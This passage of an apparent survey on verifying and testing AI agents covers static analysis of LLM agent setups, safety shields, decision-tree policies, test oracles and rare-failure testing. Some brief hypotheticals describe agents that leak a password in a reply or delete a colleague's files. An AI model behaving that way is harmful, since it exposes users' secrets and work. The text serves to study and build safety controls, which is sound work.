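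Transformers can be hard to check even when they use fixed-size numbers. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* analyses a kind of transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can take an exponential amount of memory. This is because a transformer whose size is polynomial in N can count up to 2^(2^N), which is about 18 billion billion for N = 6. The shortest input that triggers a forbidden output can therefore be far longer than anything a tester would try. Such an input would also be longer than any real model's context, so an owner who sets a realistic limit on length can ignore it.

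A language model agent runs in repeated passes, reading the text it wrote in earlier ones. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer that works this way can carry out any computation. The proof simulates counter machines, as the proof for control loops does.

A real language model has a limited context and uses fixed-precision numbers, so these questions are decidable in principle. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ contexts of just 100 tokens, which is too many to check one by one.

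### Long tasks and vague requirements

These agents now take on long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about one hour for the best models, mostly on software tasks, and it has risen steeply since. An agent may take more or less time than the person, but some do run for long periods. In security tests that Anthropic investigated, single runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work.

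It is also much harder to state what such an agent must not do. The one-variable controller's specification is that |x| never exceeds 2, but there is no such formula for "do no harm". In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) think that some harms, such as breaches of privacy, can be specified formally, but not all. Their example of one that can't is graphic images, because what counts as graphic depends on the culture.

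### Checking everything around the model

Barke and Murali propose to analyse the parts of an agent that people can read before the run, including its prompts, tool descriptions, permissions and the order in which a task should proceed. The analyser treats the language model as opaque and checks whether the setup allows something bad to happen, without trying to predict what the model will do.

A shop's refund agent may be prompted to refund returned items but have no tool for checking whether an item has arrived. An analyser can spot this gap without running the agent. It can also check that a refund is positive and no larger than the order total, and that the order number comes from an earlier lookup, so that the model can't invent one. It can also look for paths through the workflow that lead to a refund before the item has arrived.

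These checks differ in what they can guarantee. An analyser can confirm that a prompt includes an instruction to ask before paying, but the model may ignore it. If the payment tool blocks unconfirmed payments, the model cannot make one. A proof about an opaque model therefore has to rely on restrictions in ordinary code.

### No deletion without ownership

One of Barke and Murali's sample rules is that an agent may not delete a resource unless it has owned that resource earlier in the session. Suppose an agent has three tools, for listing, creating and deleting files. Creating a file makes the agent its owner. The analyser assumes the model may call any tool with any file name at any time. It then has to consider only two situations for each file.

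| Situation of the file | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| never owned | list | still never owned |
| never owned | create | owned |
| never owned | delete | breaks the rule |
| owned | any | rule holds |

If the delete tool accepts every name, the analyser finds a two-call violation in which the agent lists the files and then deletes one that belongs to somebody else. The owner can fix this by making the tool check ownership and refuse if the check fails. Then the third row no longer leads to a deletion, and no sequence of calls can break the rule.

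This is an invariant, like the interval [−1, 1] for the halving controller. It holds for runs of any length, regardless of the model's weights or what its context contains. The proof is short because it treats the model as a source of arbitrary calls, which does not require analyzing its billions of weights.

The proof depends on an accurate description of the tools. If "create" silently overwrites existing files, the agent can destroy a colleague's work and become the owner of the file. If the agent also has a tool that runs arbitrary commands, a sound analyser has to assume that any command may delete any file, so it will flag every such setup.

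The rule itself is also imperfect. It would allow an agent to create a file, hand it over to a colleague and then delete it, because the agent owned the file earlier. It would also prevent an agent whose job is to clear out last year's files from deleting any of them.

### Where agents differ from ordinary programs

Barke and Murali name three assumptions of program analysis that do not carry over cleanly to agents.

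Analysts usually assume that the program is fixed before it runs, but an agent may rewrite its own plans, instructions and stored notes, or produce new code. Notes change how the agent behaves without changing its weights, so a certificate for a range of weights doesn't restrict the notes. In the deletion example, the ownership rule still holds after such changes only because the model cannot edit the delete tool's code.

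The basic terms of a specification can also normally be checked definitively. For example, a program can look up whether the agent created a file. But in Barke and Murali's example, another model may have to determine whether food is rotten, and that model can be wrong. A proof that a cooking agent never serves food the model classifies as rotten then guarantees that the agent never serves rotten food only if the model's classifications are correct.

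The last assumption is that a run has one correct description. Suppose no agent may acquire a resource twice without a release in between, and an agent that holds a resource asks a helper to work on it. The agent's release may appear before the helper starts in one log and after the helper has finished in another. The run obeys the rule according to the first log but breaks it according to the second, so whoever writes the rule also has to define how events are logged.

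Rules about events can also miss an event that nobody thought to include. Barke and Murali describe an email agent that may reply to a sender after reading their message, unless the address does not accept replies. The agent reads the message, leaks a password and then sends its reply. It has followed the rule, because the rule covers only reading and sending.

They suggest forbidding everything the owner has not explicitly allowed. If the agent may only read and reply, a leak through any other channel counts as a violation. But the agent could still put the password into the reply. Another of their sample rules forbids sending out anything derived from a confidential source. With an opaque model, a sound analyser cannot determine which words of a reply derive from the password, so it must treat all of them as possibly derived from it. The rule therefore blocks every reply once the agent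 has read the password. The owner can avoid this by keeping the password out of the context, for example with a tool that logs in on the agent's behalf.

Barke and Murali's essay sets out a research agenda and contains no measurements. They also expect that checks before the run will not be enough on their own, because tool results arrive and circumstances change while the agent works. They therefore combine these checks with monitoring during the run.

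## Can safety be guaranteed without analysing the network?

A *shield* can guarantee safety without analysis of the network by blocking or replacing unsafe actions while the agent runs. The guarantee holds for any policy, but only if the environment behaves like the model used to compute the shield. Another option is to replace the network with a policy that is easier to analyse, such as a small decision tree, but that policy still needs a safety proof.

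### Working backwards from a crash

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed calculating a shield from a model of the environment and a precise statement of what the agent must never do.

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor towards a wall. Its state is its distance from the wall, in whole metres, and its speed, from 0 to 3 metres per step. At each step the robot lowers its speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, then moves forward at the new speed. The floor may be slippery, so a moving robot sometimes slides one metre further. The robot crashes if the distance falls to 0 or below.

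The calculation starts from the crash states and works backwards. In each round, it marks a state as dangerous if every available action could lead to a crash or to a state it has already marked.

In the first round, the calculation looks for states where even braking could cause a crash. A robot braking from speed 2 still moves 1 or 2 metres, so distances of 1 and 2 metres from the wall are dangerous. A robot braking from speed 3 moves 2 or 3 metres, so distances of 1 to 3 metres are dangerous. The second round adds speed 3 at distances of 4 and 5 metres, because braking there could leave the robot 1 or 2 metres from the wall at speed 2. A third round finds nothing new, so the calculation stops.

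| Speed | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m | 6 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | round 1 | round 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | round 2 | safe |

The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is safe. For example, it stops a robot 5 metres from the wall at speed 1 from speeding up, because the robot could end up 2 metres from the wall at speed 2. It permits the same action at 6 metres.

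### Why the policy does not matter

Every safe state has at least one action that leads only to safe states, since otherwise the calculation would have marked the state as dangerous. A robot that starts in a safe state and takes only permitted actions therefore stays in safe states forever, so the safe states form an invariant.

This argument does not depend on how the robot chooses among the permitted actions, so the network can have billions of weights, keep a memory or learn during service, all of which make proofs about it harder. The shield also works during training, when the agent tries random actions. The control envelopes of Teuber and colleagues also list permitted actions, but a verifier had to prove that the network never chose a forbidden one, whereas a shield enforces the list.

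*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two ways to shield an agent. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces a forbidden action with a safe one, such as braking. A post-shield is easier to add to existing software, but it can disturb training if the agent receives the reward for an action it did not choose.

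### What a shield costs

A shield can prevent an agent from doing its job. If the robot stops 2 metres from the wall, it can never reach a charger 1 metre from the wall, because on a slippery floor it might travel the full 2 metres and hit the wall. The shield forbids the robot from setting off, however rarely the floor is slippery.

A less strict shield permits an action if the probability of harm within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests this on a simulated drone that delivers a package in a grid of buildings, where the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course in each cell. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away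 from them. With a threshold of zero, it flew all the way around them and earned less reward. With either of the shields that allowed some risk, the drone also learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield.

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose action A never causes harm, action B causes harm 8% of the time, and the shield blocks only actions with a risk above 10%. The shield permits B at every step, and an agent that takes it four times has a 28% chance of causing harm at least once.

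*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving the agent a risk budget. An agent that starts with a budget of 10% and survives action B has about 2.2% left. That is too little to choose B again outright, but the agent may still take it at random with a probability of about one quarter. The total risk stays within 10% however long the agent runs.

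Building the model usually takes more effort. Pranger and Könighofer attribute the limited use of shields in reinforcement learning to this effort and a lack of convenient tools. Their library, TempestPy, connects shields to common training software and automatically writes the models for a collection of small grid worlds. For any other environment, the user has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. For the congestion controller, that would mean modelling queues and other senders that it cannot observe.

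A shield based on a wrong model can permit a crash. Suppose the floor lets the robot slide two metres instead of one. At 6 metres from the wall and speed 3, the robot brakes as the shield requires, ends up 2 metres away at speed 2, and may crash at the next step. A shield also relies on the agent's sensors. It can keep a drone out of every cell that the model marks as a building, but this doesn't help if the camera software misclassifies a building as sky.

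### Looking ahead in Atari games

Atari games are hard to model because their rules are hidden inside an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, used the emulator instead of a model. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. These included not losing a life, not overheating the gun in Assault and not stepping out of bounds in the basketball game Double Dunk. Small programs checked the properties by reading the number of lives, the score or the colours of certain pixels.

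The team tested seven agents from five well-known training methods. The games and agents were deterministic except for the wait before an agent started to play, which could be any of 30 lengths. Thirty runs therefore covered every possible outcome in this setup, so passing all of them amounted to a proof.

Seven agents were each tested on 43 properties, and they passed in only 72 of the 301 cases. Twenty-four properties were violated by every agent, and only four held for all of them. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (the correlation was 0.69), but none reached 50% on the safety measure. Some failures were easy to avoid. In Assault, all seven agents overheated the gun, which they could have prevented by pausing their fire for a moment.

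The team then built a shield that, before each action, runs the agent's preferred actions in the emulator for five steps. If nothing bad happens, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield returns to the current moment and tries other sequences until it finds a safe one. With 18 possible actions, there are up to 1.9 million five-step sequences, but the shield rarely has to search because the agent's own plan is usually safe.

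Giacobbe and colleagues tried the shield on two agents, called DQN and IQN after their training methods. Without further training, both then satisfied all the *shallow* properties, which an agent can violate only through its actions in the last ten frames. The shield also secured some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs. But DQN still violated 26 properties and IQN 21 in every run, with or without the shield. In a shorter conference version, with 42 properties and six agents, they report that the shield secured the shallow properties for every agent.

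A bounded look-ahead can't guarantee safety for unlimited time, because an agent may make the decisive mistake long before the harm occurs. In Bowling, one property requires the ball to hit at least one pin. The player throws the ball hundreds of frames before it reaches the pins, so by the time a miss falls within the shield's look-ahead, no action can prevent it, and the shield lets the agent continue. Looking 100 steps ahead could require checking more than 10¹²⁵ sequences of actions.

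The same happens in the corridor if the shield looks only one step ahead. A robot 8 metres from the wall at speed 3 can keep its speed for one step without crashing, so the shield permits it. But the robot is then 4 or 5 metres from the wall, where a crash at that speed may be unavoidable. Looking three steps ahead is enough in this corridor, because the backward calculation found every dangerous state in two rounds. Nobody has done that calculation for an Atari game, so the number of steps needed there is unknown.

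The method also needs an environment that the shield can copy and rewind, such as an emulator. The internet cannot be copied or rewound, so a congestion controller would need a simulator, which may be inaccurate.

### Larger and less familiar environments

Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with discrete states. Work from 2025 and 2026 extends shields to environments that are larger or that the owner knows less about.

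If an agent cannot observe its exact state, the shield has to keep track of the set of states the agent might be in. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so the calculation soon becomes too large. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the environment into parts and calculate a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all of these shields permit it. In one task, an agent with a limited view has to catch a robot before it leaves a grid. With 49,235 states, calculating a single shield for the whole grid ran out of time, but calculating shields for the parts took 4,601 seconds. Building the shields requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the real environment allows a transition that the model leaves out, the agent may still break the safety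 rule.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the owner knows the possible states but not the probabilities. They try every action in every state of a simulator many times, calculate a range for each probability, and build a shield that assumes the worst values in those ranges. They can be 95% confident that all the ranges are correct at once. The remaining 5% is the chance that the sampling was misleading, and it applies once to the whole shield, so it does not grow with the length of the run.

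The team tested the method on media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement, and in other cases the agent was safe but earned little reward. With more samples, the agent did almost as well as one whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents whose shields used the best single estimate of each probability often earned more reward, but frequently missed the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

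But sampling cannot prove that a transition never happens. The guarantee therefore depends on assuming either that the owner knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a certain probability. The guarantee also applies only to the environment that produced the samples, so it does not cover a deployment where the probabilities have changed.

*ProSh* (2025) needs no model because it learns to estimate the risk of each action. But its guarantee depends on the accuracy of this estimate, and shields were supposed to avoid relying on learned estimates.

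### Decision trees

A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the state. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced Viper, a method that trains a tree to imitate a neural network. Viper repeatedly runs the tree in the environment, labels each state the tree visits with the network's best action, and trains a new tree on all the labelled states so far. The paper used an invariant to verify a tree that plays a simple version of Pong.

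Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, used Viper to obtain a tree that balances a pole on a cart. Schilling and colleagues show the whole tree on a slide, and it is small enough to write as a short program:

```
def policy(angle, turning_speed):
    if angle <= -0.014:
        return LEFT
    if turning_speed <= -0.201:
        return LEFT
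    return RIGHT
```

Their tool proved in under a minute that this policy keeps the pole within a narrow angle of upright forever. It follows a set of states through the tree and splits the set only when a test would send its states down different branches.

They also trained a tree with 177 nodes to imitate a network that flies a quadrotor. The tool proved in at most 6.5 minutes that the quadrotor stays in its corridor and reaches the goal within 30 decisions. An earlier team had to divide the start states into 16 pieces to prove the network itself safe, and each piece took 10 to 59 minutes.

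The proof for the quadrotor covers the tree but not the network, which the tree only imitates. The owner therefore has to deploy the tree, even if it flies less well. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) avoids this by converting a network into a tree that computes exactly the same function, so a proof about the tree also covers the network. However, an exact tree can be very large, because it may need a separate branch for each of the network's linear pieces.

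Trees also make one part of the analysis harder, because two almost identical states can lead to opposite actions if one of the tree's tests separates them. The analysis has to split any set of states that straddles such a boundary, and the number of pieces can multiply at every step. Schilling and colleagues tried and failed to verify a tree for a cart whose pole starts out hanging down.

### Training and checking in turns

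The owner can also train a policy in a way that makes it easier to check. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into boxes and gives the network only the box that contains the current state. The network then chooses one action for the whole box, so running it once per box reveals its entire behaviour. A model checker, a tool that explores all runs of a finite model, tests the requirements on the graph of boxes. If it finds a violation, the method splits the boxes involved and resumes training.

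The one-variable task shows why splitting boxes helps. Suppose the owner requires the state to be within 0.25 of zero after every step. With two boxes, [−1, 0] and [0, 1], no policy can satisfy this, because subtracting one correction from a box of width 1 leaves its width unchanged, and the allowed range is only 0.5 wide. If each box is split in half, the corrections −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 move all four boxes to [−0.25, 0.25], and the requirement holds forever.

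Jin and colleagues tested the method on six control tasks. The agents provably satisfied the requirements and earned about as much reward as conventionally trained ones, or more. But Aurora, a congestion controller, has 30 inputs, and halving the range of each just once would create about a billion boxes.

### A readable policy still runs in a loop

Safety over unlimited time is still undecidable if a decision tree replaces the network, because trees can simulate the same two-counter machines that Schilling and Zimmermann built from ReLUs. Schilling and colleagues prove that this holds even when the environment only adds the chosen action to the state.

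With a limit on the number of steps, the problem for these simple environments is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with a reasonable amount of memory but may need an impractical amount of time. The pole-balancing tree was easy to verify partly because it has only two questions and partly because the sets of states stopped growing after a few steps. Such a proof might never be possible for a tree of the same size in another environment.

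## What does a test of an agent check?

A test checks whether an agent that starts in a particular situation behaves as a stated rule requires. It is narrower than a benchmark score, which averages over many runs, but it shows which situations the agent can handle. Tests are hard to write because many simulators cannot start in a chosen situation, runs vary at random, and often nobody knows what the agent should have done.

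### A score and a test

In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) had two trained agents play Connect Four, in which players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and try to line up four. The team chose the column of the first player's opening disc and let the agents play on. The second player always won after four of the openings and always lost after the other three. If all seven openings were equally common, a benchmark would report a 57% win rate for the second player, which would be correct but would not show that this agent always loses after three of the openings.

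In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) define the parts of a test. A *test case* is a start state and a key that fixes every random number the simulator draws. Running the policy from that state produces a list of states, actions and rewards, and an *oracle* is a rule that marks this list "pass" or "fail". For the one-variable controller, the test case could start at x = 1, the run could last ten steps, and the oracle could fail any run in which |x| exceeds 2. The halving controller passes this test, and the controller with swapped weights fails it at the second step.

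Fixing the key makes a failure repeatable. If the policy draws actions at random, Betten and colleagues make it always take the most likely one. An owner who deploys the random version has then tested a slightly different agent from the one deployed. The alternative is to run each test many times and decide how many passes are enough.

### Breakout with one brick left

Choosing the start state is often the first obstacle. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games for research, runs the original games in an emulator and outputs the picture or the console's 1,024 bits of memory. Its designers found which bits store the score, but a tester who wants to change the ball's direction would first have to work out which bits store that.

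Tosch and colleagues therefore rewrote the games as ordinary programs for Toybox. A tester can pause a game at any moment, export its state, edit it and resume. The rewritten games also run faster. On a laptop, Breakout runs at about 230,000 frames a second, compared with 52,000 in the emulator. The rewritten games look almost identical to the originals but do not reproduce every quirk, so a result from Toybox may not hold exactly for the Atari version.

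The 2018 paper used Toybox for *acceptance tests*, which decide whether a finished agent is good enough to use. It tested two Breakout agents trained with the same method, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. Their average scores were 407 and 777. Winning the game means clearing two levels worth 432 points each, so the second agent looks close to perfect. The team set three requirements:

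- The agent quickly removes any single brick that remains.
- The agent hits the ball whatever its starting angle.
- The agent quickly opens a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounces around above the bricks and removes many at once.

The tunnel requirement tests a claim from 2015, when researchers speculated that a high-scoring agent had learned to dig tunnels as a strategy.

Both agents act partly at random, so the team ran 30 trials for each condition. In each trial, the agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play, and running out of time counted as a failure.

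With one brick left, the median time to remove it ranged from about 20 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. The longer-trained agent removed more of the bricks quickly, but its slowest bricks took just as long. The slow bricks formed no obvious pattern, whereas a player who can aim should do about equally well on the left and the right. The agents may rarely have been left with only one of those bricks during training, memorised a sequence of actions, or learned only to keep the ball in play, but the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

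Both agents handled most starting angles well, including some they may never have seen in training. For nearly every angle, the longer-trained agent cleared the whole level in at least one of its 30 trials, which shows that it can do so but not that it does so reliably. It had more trouble with vertical angles, and sometimes hit the ball straight up from the centre of the paddle over and over without making progress. An oracle that only checks whether the agent loses the ball would pass such a run.

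To test for tunnels, the team removed all but one brick from a column, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel, and repeated this with each brick on the board as the one left. The agents mostly did not aim for the remaining brick. The agent with less training kept sending the ball to the right side, and the one with more training kept sending it to the centre column, whatever the board looked like. The team concluded that neither agent met the tunnel requirement. An agent that always aims at one column will eventually open a tunnel there, which looks like a strategy in ordinary games.

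### Enemies that leave their usual paths

The 2019 paper added tests for Amidar, a maze game in which the player must avoid enemies. In the Atari version, the enemies appear to follow fixed loops, probably stored in a table. Tosch and colleagues trained an agent against such enemies and then changed how the enemies moved. Some moved diagonally across the board and bounced off its edges, some turned at random at each junction, and some chased the player on sight.

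In one test, the enemies started close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well because it immediately used its jump button, which lets the player get past enemies. When the team disabled jumping, the agent died quickly if the enemies followed any of the three new movement rules, but not if they followed their original loops. The team concluded that the agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies and may have memorised their paths.

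This is plausible, but the test with nearby enemies is weak evidence for it. According to the paper, an enemy on a stored path jumps back to the next point of that path, wherever the tester puts it. So with the original loops, the agent never faced a group of nearby enemies, and its survival there reveals little about memory. A tester has to check that an edited start state lasts beyond the first frame.

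A test can also be uninformative if the agent can do fairly well without the behavior being tested. In Space Invaders, the player can hide from enemy fire under three shields. The team removed two of them to see whether the agent would use the remaining one more, but the agent stayed in its usual places. Even random actions do fairly well in this version of the game, so an agent has little reason to learn to use shields.

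### Three oracles, three verdicts

Most tasks have no single correct behaviour to compare an agent's behaviour with. *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two controllers that balance a pendulum. One takes 10 seconds on average but overshoots by up to 15 degrees, while the other takes 15 seconds and overshoots by at most 5 degrees. Neither is wrong unless somebody has set a limit on the time or the overshoot.

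The simplest oracle checks for crashes and broken rules. It requires few resources and is rarely controversial, but it passes an agent that performs poorly without crashing or breaking a rule, such as a robot arm that wastes energy.

*Reference runs* can catch such agents. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, describe a tool called Delta that first tests an agent for crashes and records everything it does. Delta then trains a second agent, the challenger, on these records alone, without any further contact with the environment. Both agents start from the same state, and Delta reports an issue if

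R(challenger) > R(agent) + δ

where R is the total reward of a run and δ is a tolerance. The method assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic, because otherwise the challenger could win by luck.

Delta found an average of 2,518 issues in each of five environments, about 50% more than the methods it was compared with. However, each issue is a start state, so one weakness can account for hundreds of them. The experiments also set δ to zero, so even the smallest difference in reward counted as an issue.

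He and colleagues argue that the agent is close to optimal if the challenger does not win, but the challenger may fail to win only because it is weak. It learned only from the agent's own runs, so a good move that never occurs in them is hard for it to discover. Delta also scores both agents with the reward that the tested agent was trained on, so it cannot reveal a badly chosen reward, which is the suspected cause of Pensieve's low video quality.

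*Metamorphic testing* compares two runs of the same agent. The tester states how a change to the input should affect the result, without saying what either result should be. For example, a landing spacecraft should use more thrust if gravity is stronger. Gross and colleagues used a version of this method to test a policy that balances a pole on a cart. Their rule was that a policy that succeeds from one state should also succeed from an easier one. They made states easier by tilting the pole less, and found over 100 cases in which the policy succeeded from the harder state but failed from the easier one.

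An agent's failure in an easier situation is convincing because the agent has already handled a harder one. But the tester has to be right about which situation is easier. For example, if a tilted pole is already swinging back towards upright, starting it closer to upright at the same speed can make it overshoot.

The one-variable task shows how much the verdict depends on the oracle. Suppose each test starts at x = 1, and compare three oracles:

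- The rule oracle requires |x| to stay at or below 2.
- The reference oracle gives a reward of −|x| after each step and compares the agent with a controller that removes the whole error at once.
- The mirror oracle requires a run from −1 to be the exact mirror image of the run from 1.

The lopsided controller in the table multiplies positive states by −1.5 and negative states by 0.

| Controller | Run from 1 | Rule | Reference | Mirror |
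|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | pass | fail | pass |
| Swapped weights | 1, 1.5, 2.25, … | fail | fail | pass |
| Lopsided | 1, −1.5, 0, … | pass | fail | fail |

The only unsafe controller passes the mirror test, because it goes wrong in the same way on both sides. The halving controller, which is proven safe for unlimited time, fails the reference test because it is slow. Each verdict is correct for the property its oracle checks, so a report of "2,518 issues" means little unless it says which oracle was used.

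### Tests that no agent could pass

In the angle tests for Breakout, both agents scored nothing when the ball started out moving horizontally. The game has no gravity, so the ball bounces from side to side forever and never reaches a brick or the paddle. No agent could have scored, so we can't use these scores to judge either agent.

A test case is *solvable* if some sequence of actions passes it. For a small model, one can work out whether a test case is solvable. If the robot in the corridor starts 2 metres from the wall at speed 3, it crashes whatever it does, because even braking carries it 2 metres. If it starts from the same distance at speed 2, it can stop in time if the floor is not slippery at the first step, so whether that test is solvable depends on the random key as well as the start state.

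As a practical substitute in larger environments, Betten and colleagues run a set of well-trained policies on each test case and keep the case only if at least one policy passes. The difficulty of a case is the share of policies that fail it. With 15 policies, a case that 14 fail has a difficulty of 0.93.

They tried this on small versions of four Atari games, with more than 100 policies trained for each game. A run failed if it ended within ten steps. Between about 38% and 90% of the failures produced by search methods were solvable, depending on the game and the method. The lowest figure was for Space Invaders, where a simple count of failures would have included 62% that none of the policies could avoid. A better policy might still pass some of these, so an owner who discards them all could lose tests that expose a weakness common to every policy in the set.

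The remaining cases form a suite that developers can reuse for new agents. Tests made for a single policy often transfer poorly to others. In Breakout, only about 24% of 20 other policies, on average, failed tests that one policy had failed. When 15 policies were used to choose a suite from the same candidate tests, the failure rate was about 17 percentage points higher. Adding policies increases the computation proportionally, but each addition raises the suite's difficulty by less.

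Choosing only the hardest cases makes a test suite repetitive. For Space Invaders, the 2,500 hardest cases led to only about two distinct observations per test. Betten and colleagues therefore group cases by how much the policies' runs differ and how confident the policies are, and keep the hardest case in each group. This raised the number to about 31 for Space Invaders but brought no improvement in Breakout.

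The ten-step limit makes the tests quick, but they miss failures that happen after step ten. For example, an agent passes if it steers into a dead end at step 3 and dies at step 11.

### What Gimitest automates

Most reinforcement learning simulators have the standard functions `reset`, which starts a new episode, and `step`, which carries out one action. The tool Gimitest wraps both so that the tester's code runs before and after each call. That code can set the start state, change an observation, check a rule or save a record. The tester doesn't have to modify the simulator, and the same structure works for one agent or several.

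To test a policy that lands a spacecraft, Gross and colleagues fixed the shape of the ground and varied the initial push on the spacecraft. The oracle marked a run as failed if the spacecraft crashed or left the screen. A separate search method chose which pushes to try. The testing tool, Gimitest, applied each push after `reset`, ran the policy and recorded its actions.

Gimitest can also pass a simulator's source code to a language model (GPT-4), which finds quantities such as gravity and pole length and writes tests that change them. This saves work, but people still have to make the hardest decision. If a policy trained under normal gravity fails when gravity is doubled, they must decide whether it should have coped and whether any policy could have.

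Gimitest does not yet run tests in parallel, and it works only with environments that a program can reset. Its team has not studied environments that depend on separate simulators, such as the driving simulator Carla.

### Testing the program that trains the agent

The tests described so far check a finished policy. Others check the program that trained it. DRLinter also checks the program, but it reads the code, while these tests run it. Passing them still does not show that the policy is good, and a faulty program sometimes trains a good policy.

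One approach checks a single update at a time. Suppose a Q-learning program estimates the value of an action at 2. The agent then receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose best action has an estimated value of 5. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the program moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the target, the new estimate must be 2.35. A program that omits the discount gets 2.4 instead, so the test detects the error by comparing the result with 2.35.

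Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning*, automate this for Q-learning and related methods. Their harness uses *property-based testing*, in which a tool generates many inputs and checks a stated property on each. The harness compares the program's results with those of the oracle, an executable formal description of the algorithm.

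The team measured how good the tests are by making *mutants*, which are copies of a program with small deliberate faults. A test *kills* a mutant if the test fails when run on it. For 75% of the agents in the study, the test suite killed 90% of the mutants. General tests killed almost half of all mutants. These tests apply to any problem written with the team's library, so developers don't have to write them.

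Mutants, which are copies of a program with deliberately added faults, are harder to detect when the test evaluates a whole training run. Two runs of the same correct program can end with different scores, so a lower score does not prove a fault. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) discusses using a statistical test on the rewards from many episodes. That idea comes from supervised learning, where the test compares accuracy, and reward may not be a valid substitute for accuracy.

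Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for a correct score by training on tasks with a known solution. Their method uses Lyapunov functions:

1. Generate 20 simple control tasks, each with a known controller that makes a known function V fall at every step.
2. Let the program under test train an agent for each task, with a reward that is higher when V is lower.
3. For each agent, try 800 random states and count how often V falls after one step.
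4. Accept an agent if V falls often enough, and accept the program if enough of its agents are acceptable.

The team tested this on 112 versions of three training programs, half of them with bugs. The table shows results for two of the 15 settings the team tried and for a panel of three people who judged recorded runs.

| Oracle | Buggy versions caught (of 56) | Correct versions wrongly flagged (of 56) |
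|---|---|---|
| V must fall in all 800 states, for 75% of agents | 45 | 15 |
| V must fall in 95% of states, for 75% of agents | 34 | 0 |
| Human panel | 38 | 38 |

All 15 false alarms in the top row concern one program, TD3. At that setting the oracle flagged every version of TD3, with or without a bug, so it gave no information about that program. The 56 correct versions are all variants of the same three programs with harmless instructions added, so a low false-alarm rate on them may not hold for a fourth program.

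The expert panel did no better than chance, but its task was unusually hard. Each version produced six recorded runs, and the experts called a version buggy if any of its runs looked abnormal. If they misjudged 17% of the runs from correct versions, independently of each other, they would wrongly call about two thirds of those versions buggy.

An earlier experiment in the thesis *Design and Evaluation of Test Oracles for Control-CPS and Reinforcement Learning Software* (Zhang, 2026) gave people more information, showing them animations from before and after training as well as the reward curves. By majority vote, they caught 31 of 56 faulty cases and wrongly flagged one of five correct ones. An automatic oracle based on fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, caught only 13 faulty cases but raised no false alarms.

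## How do testers find rare failures, and what does finding none show?

Testers find rare failures by steering their tests towards situations in which the agent is likely to fail. A failure shows that the agent can fail, but not how often. To put an upper bound on the failure rate, testers need random runs. After n independent random runs without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, as long as the agent is used in the same conditions as in the test. A steered search that finds no failures does not provide such a bound.

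### Waiting for a failure

If a run fails with probability p, a tester who picks starting states at random needs 1/p runs on average to see the first failure. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) ran four well-trained agents from 100,000 random starting states each. An agent that balances a pole on a cart failed 226 times, and one that drives a car out of a valley failed 56 times. Random testing should therefore need about 440 runs to find a failure of the first agent and about 1,800 for the second. Over 20 repetitions, it needed an average of 492 and 2,177 runs, respectively.

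If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run, testers need a million runs on average to see a failure. At 30 seconds per run in a simulator, that takes almost a year.

Random testing is inefficient because failures often cluster in a small part of the space of starting states. Suppose an agent balancing a pole on a cart fails exactly when the cart starts near the edge of its track, the cart is moving fast and the pole is tilted. If each condition holds independently in a tenth of random starts, one random run in a thousand fails on average. A tester who begins with the most extreme starting state finds the failure on the first run.

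### Backing out of dead ends

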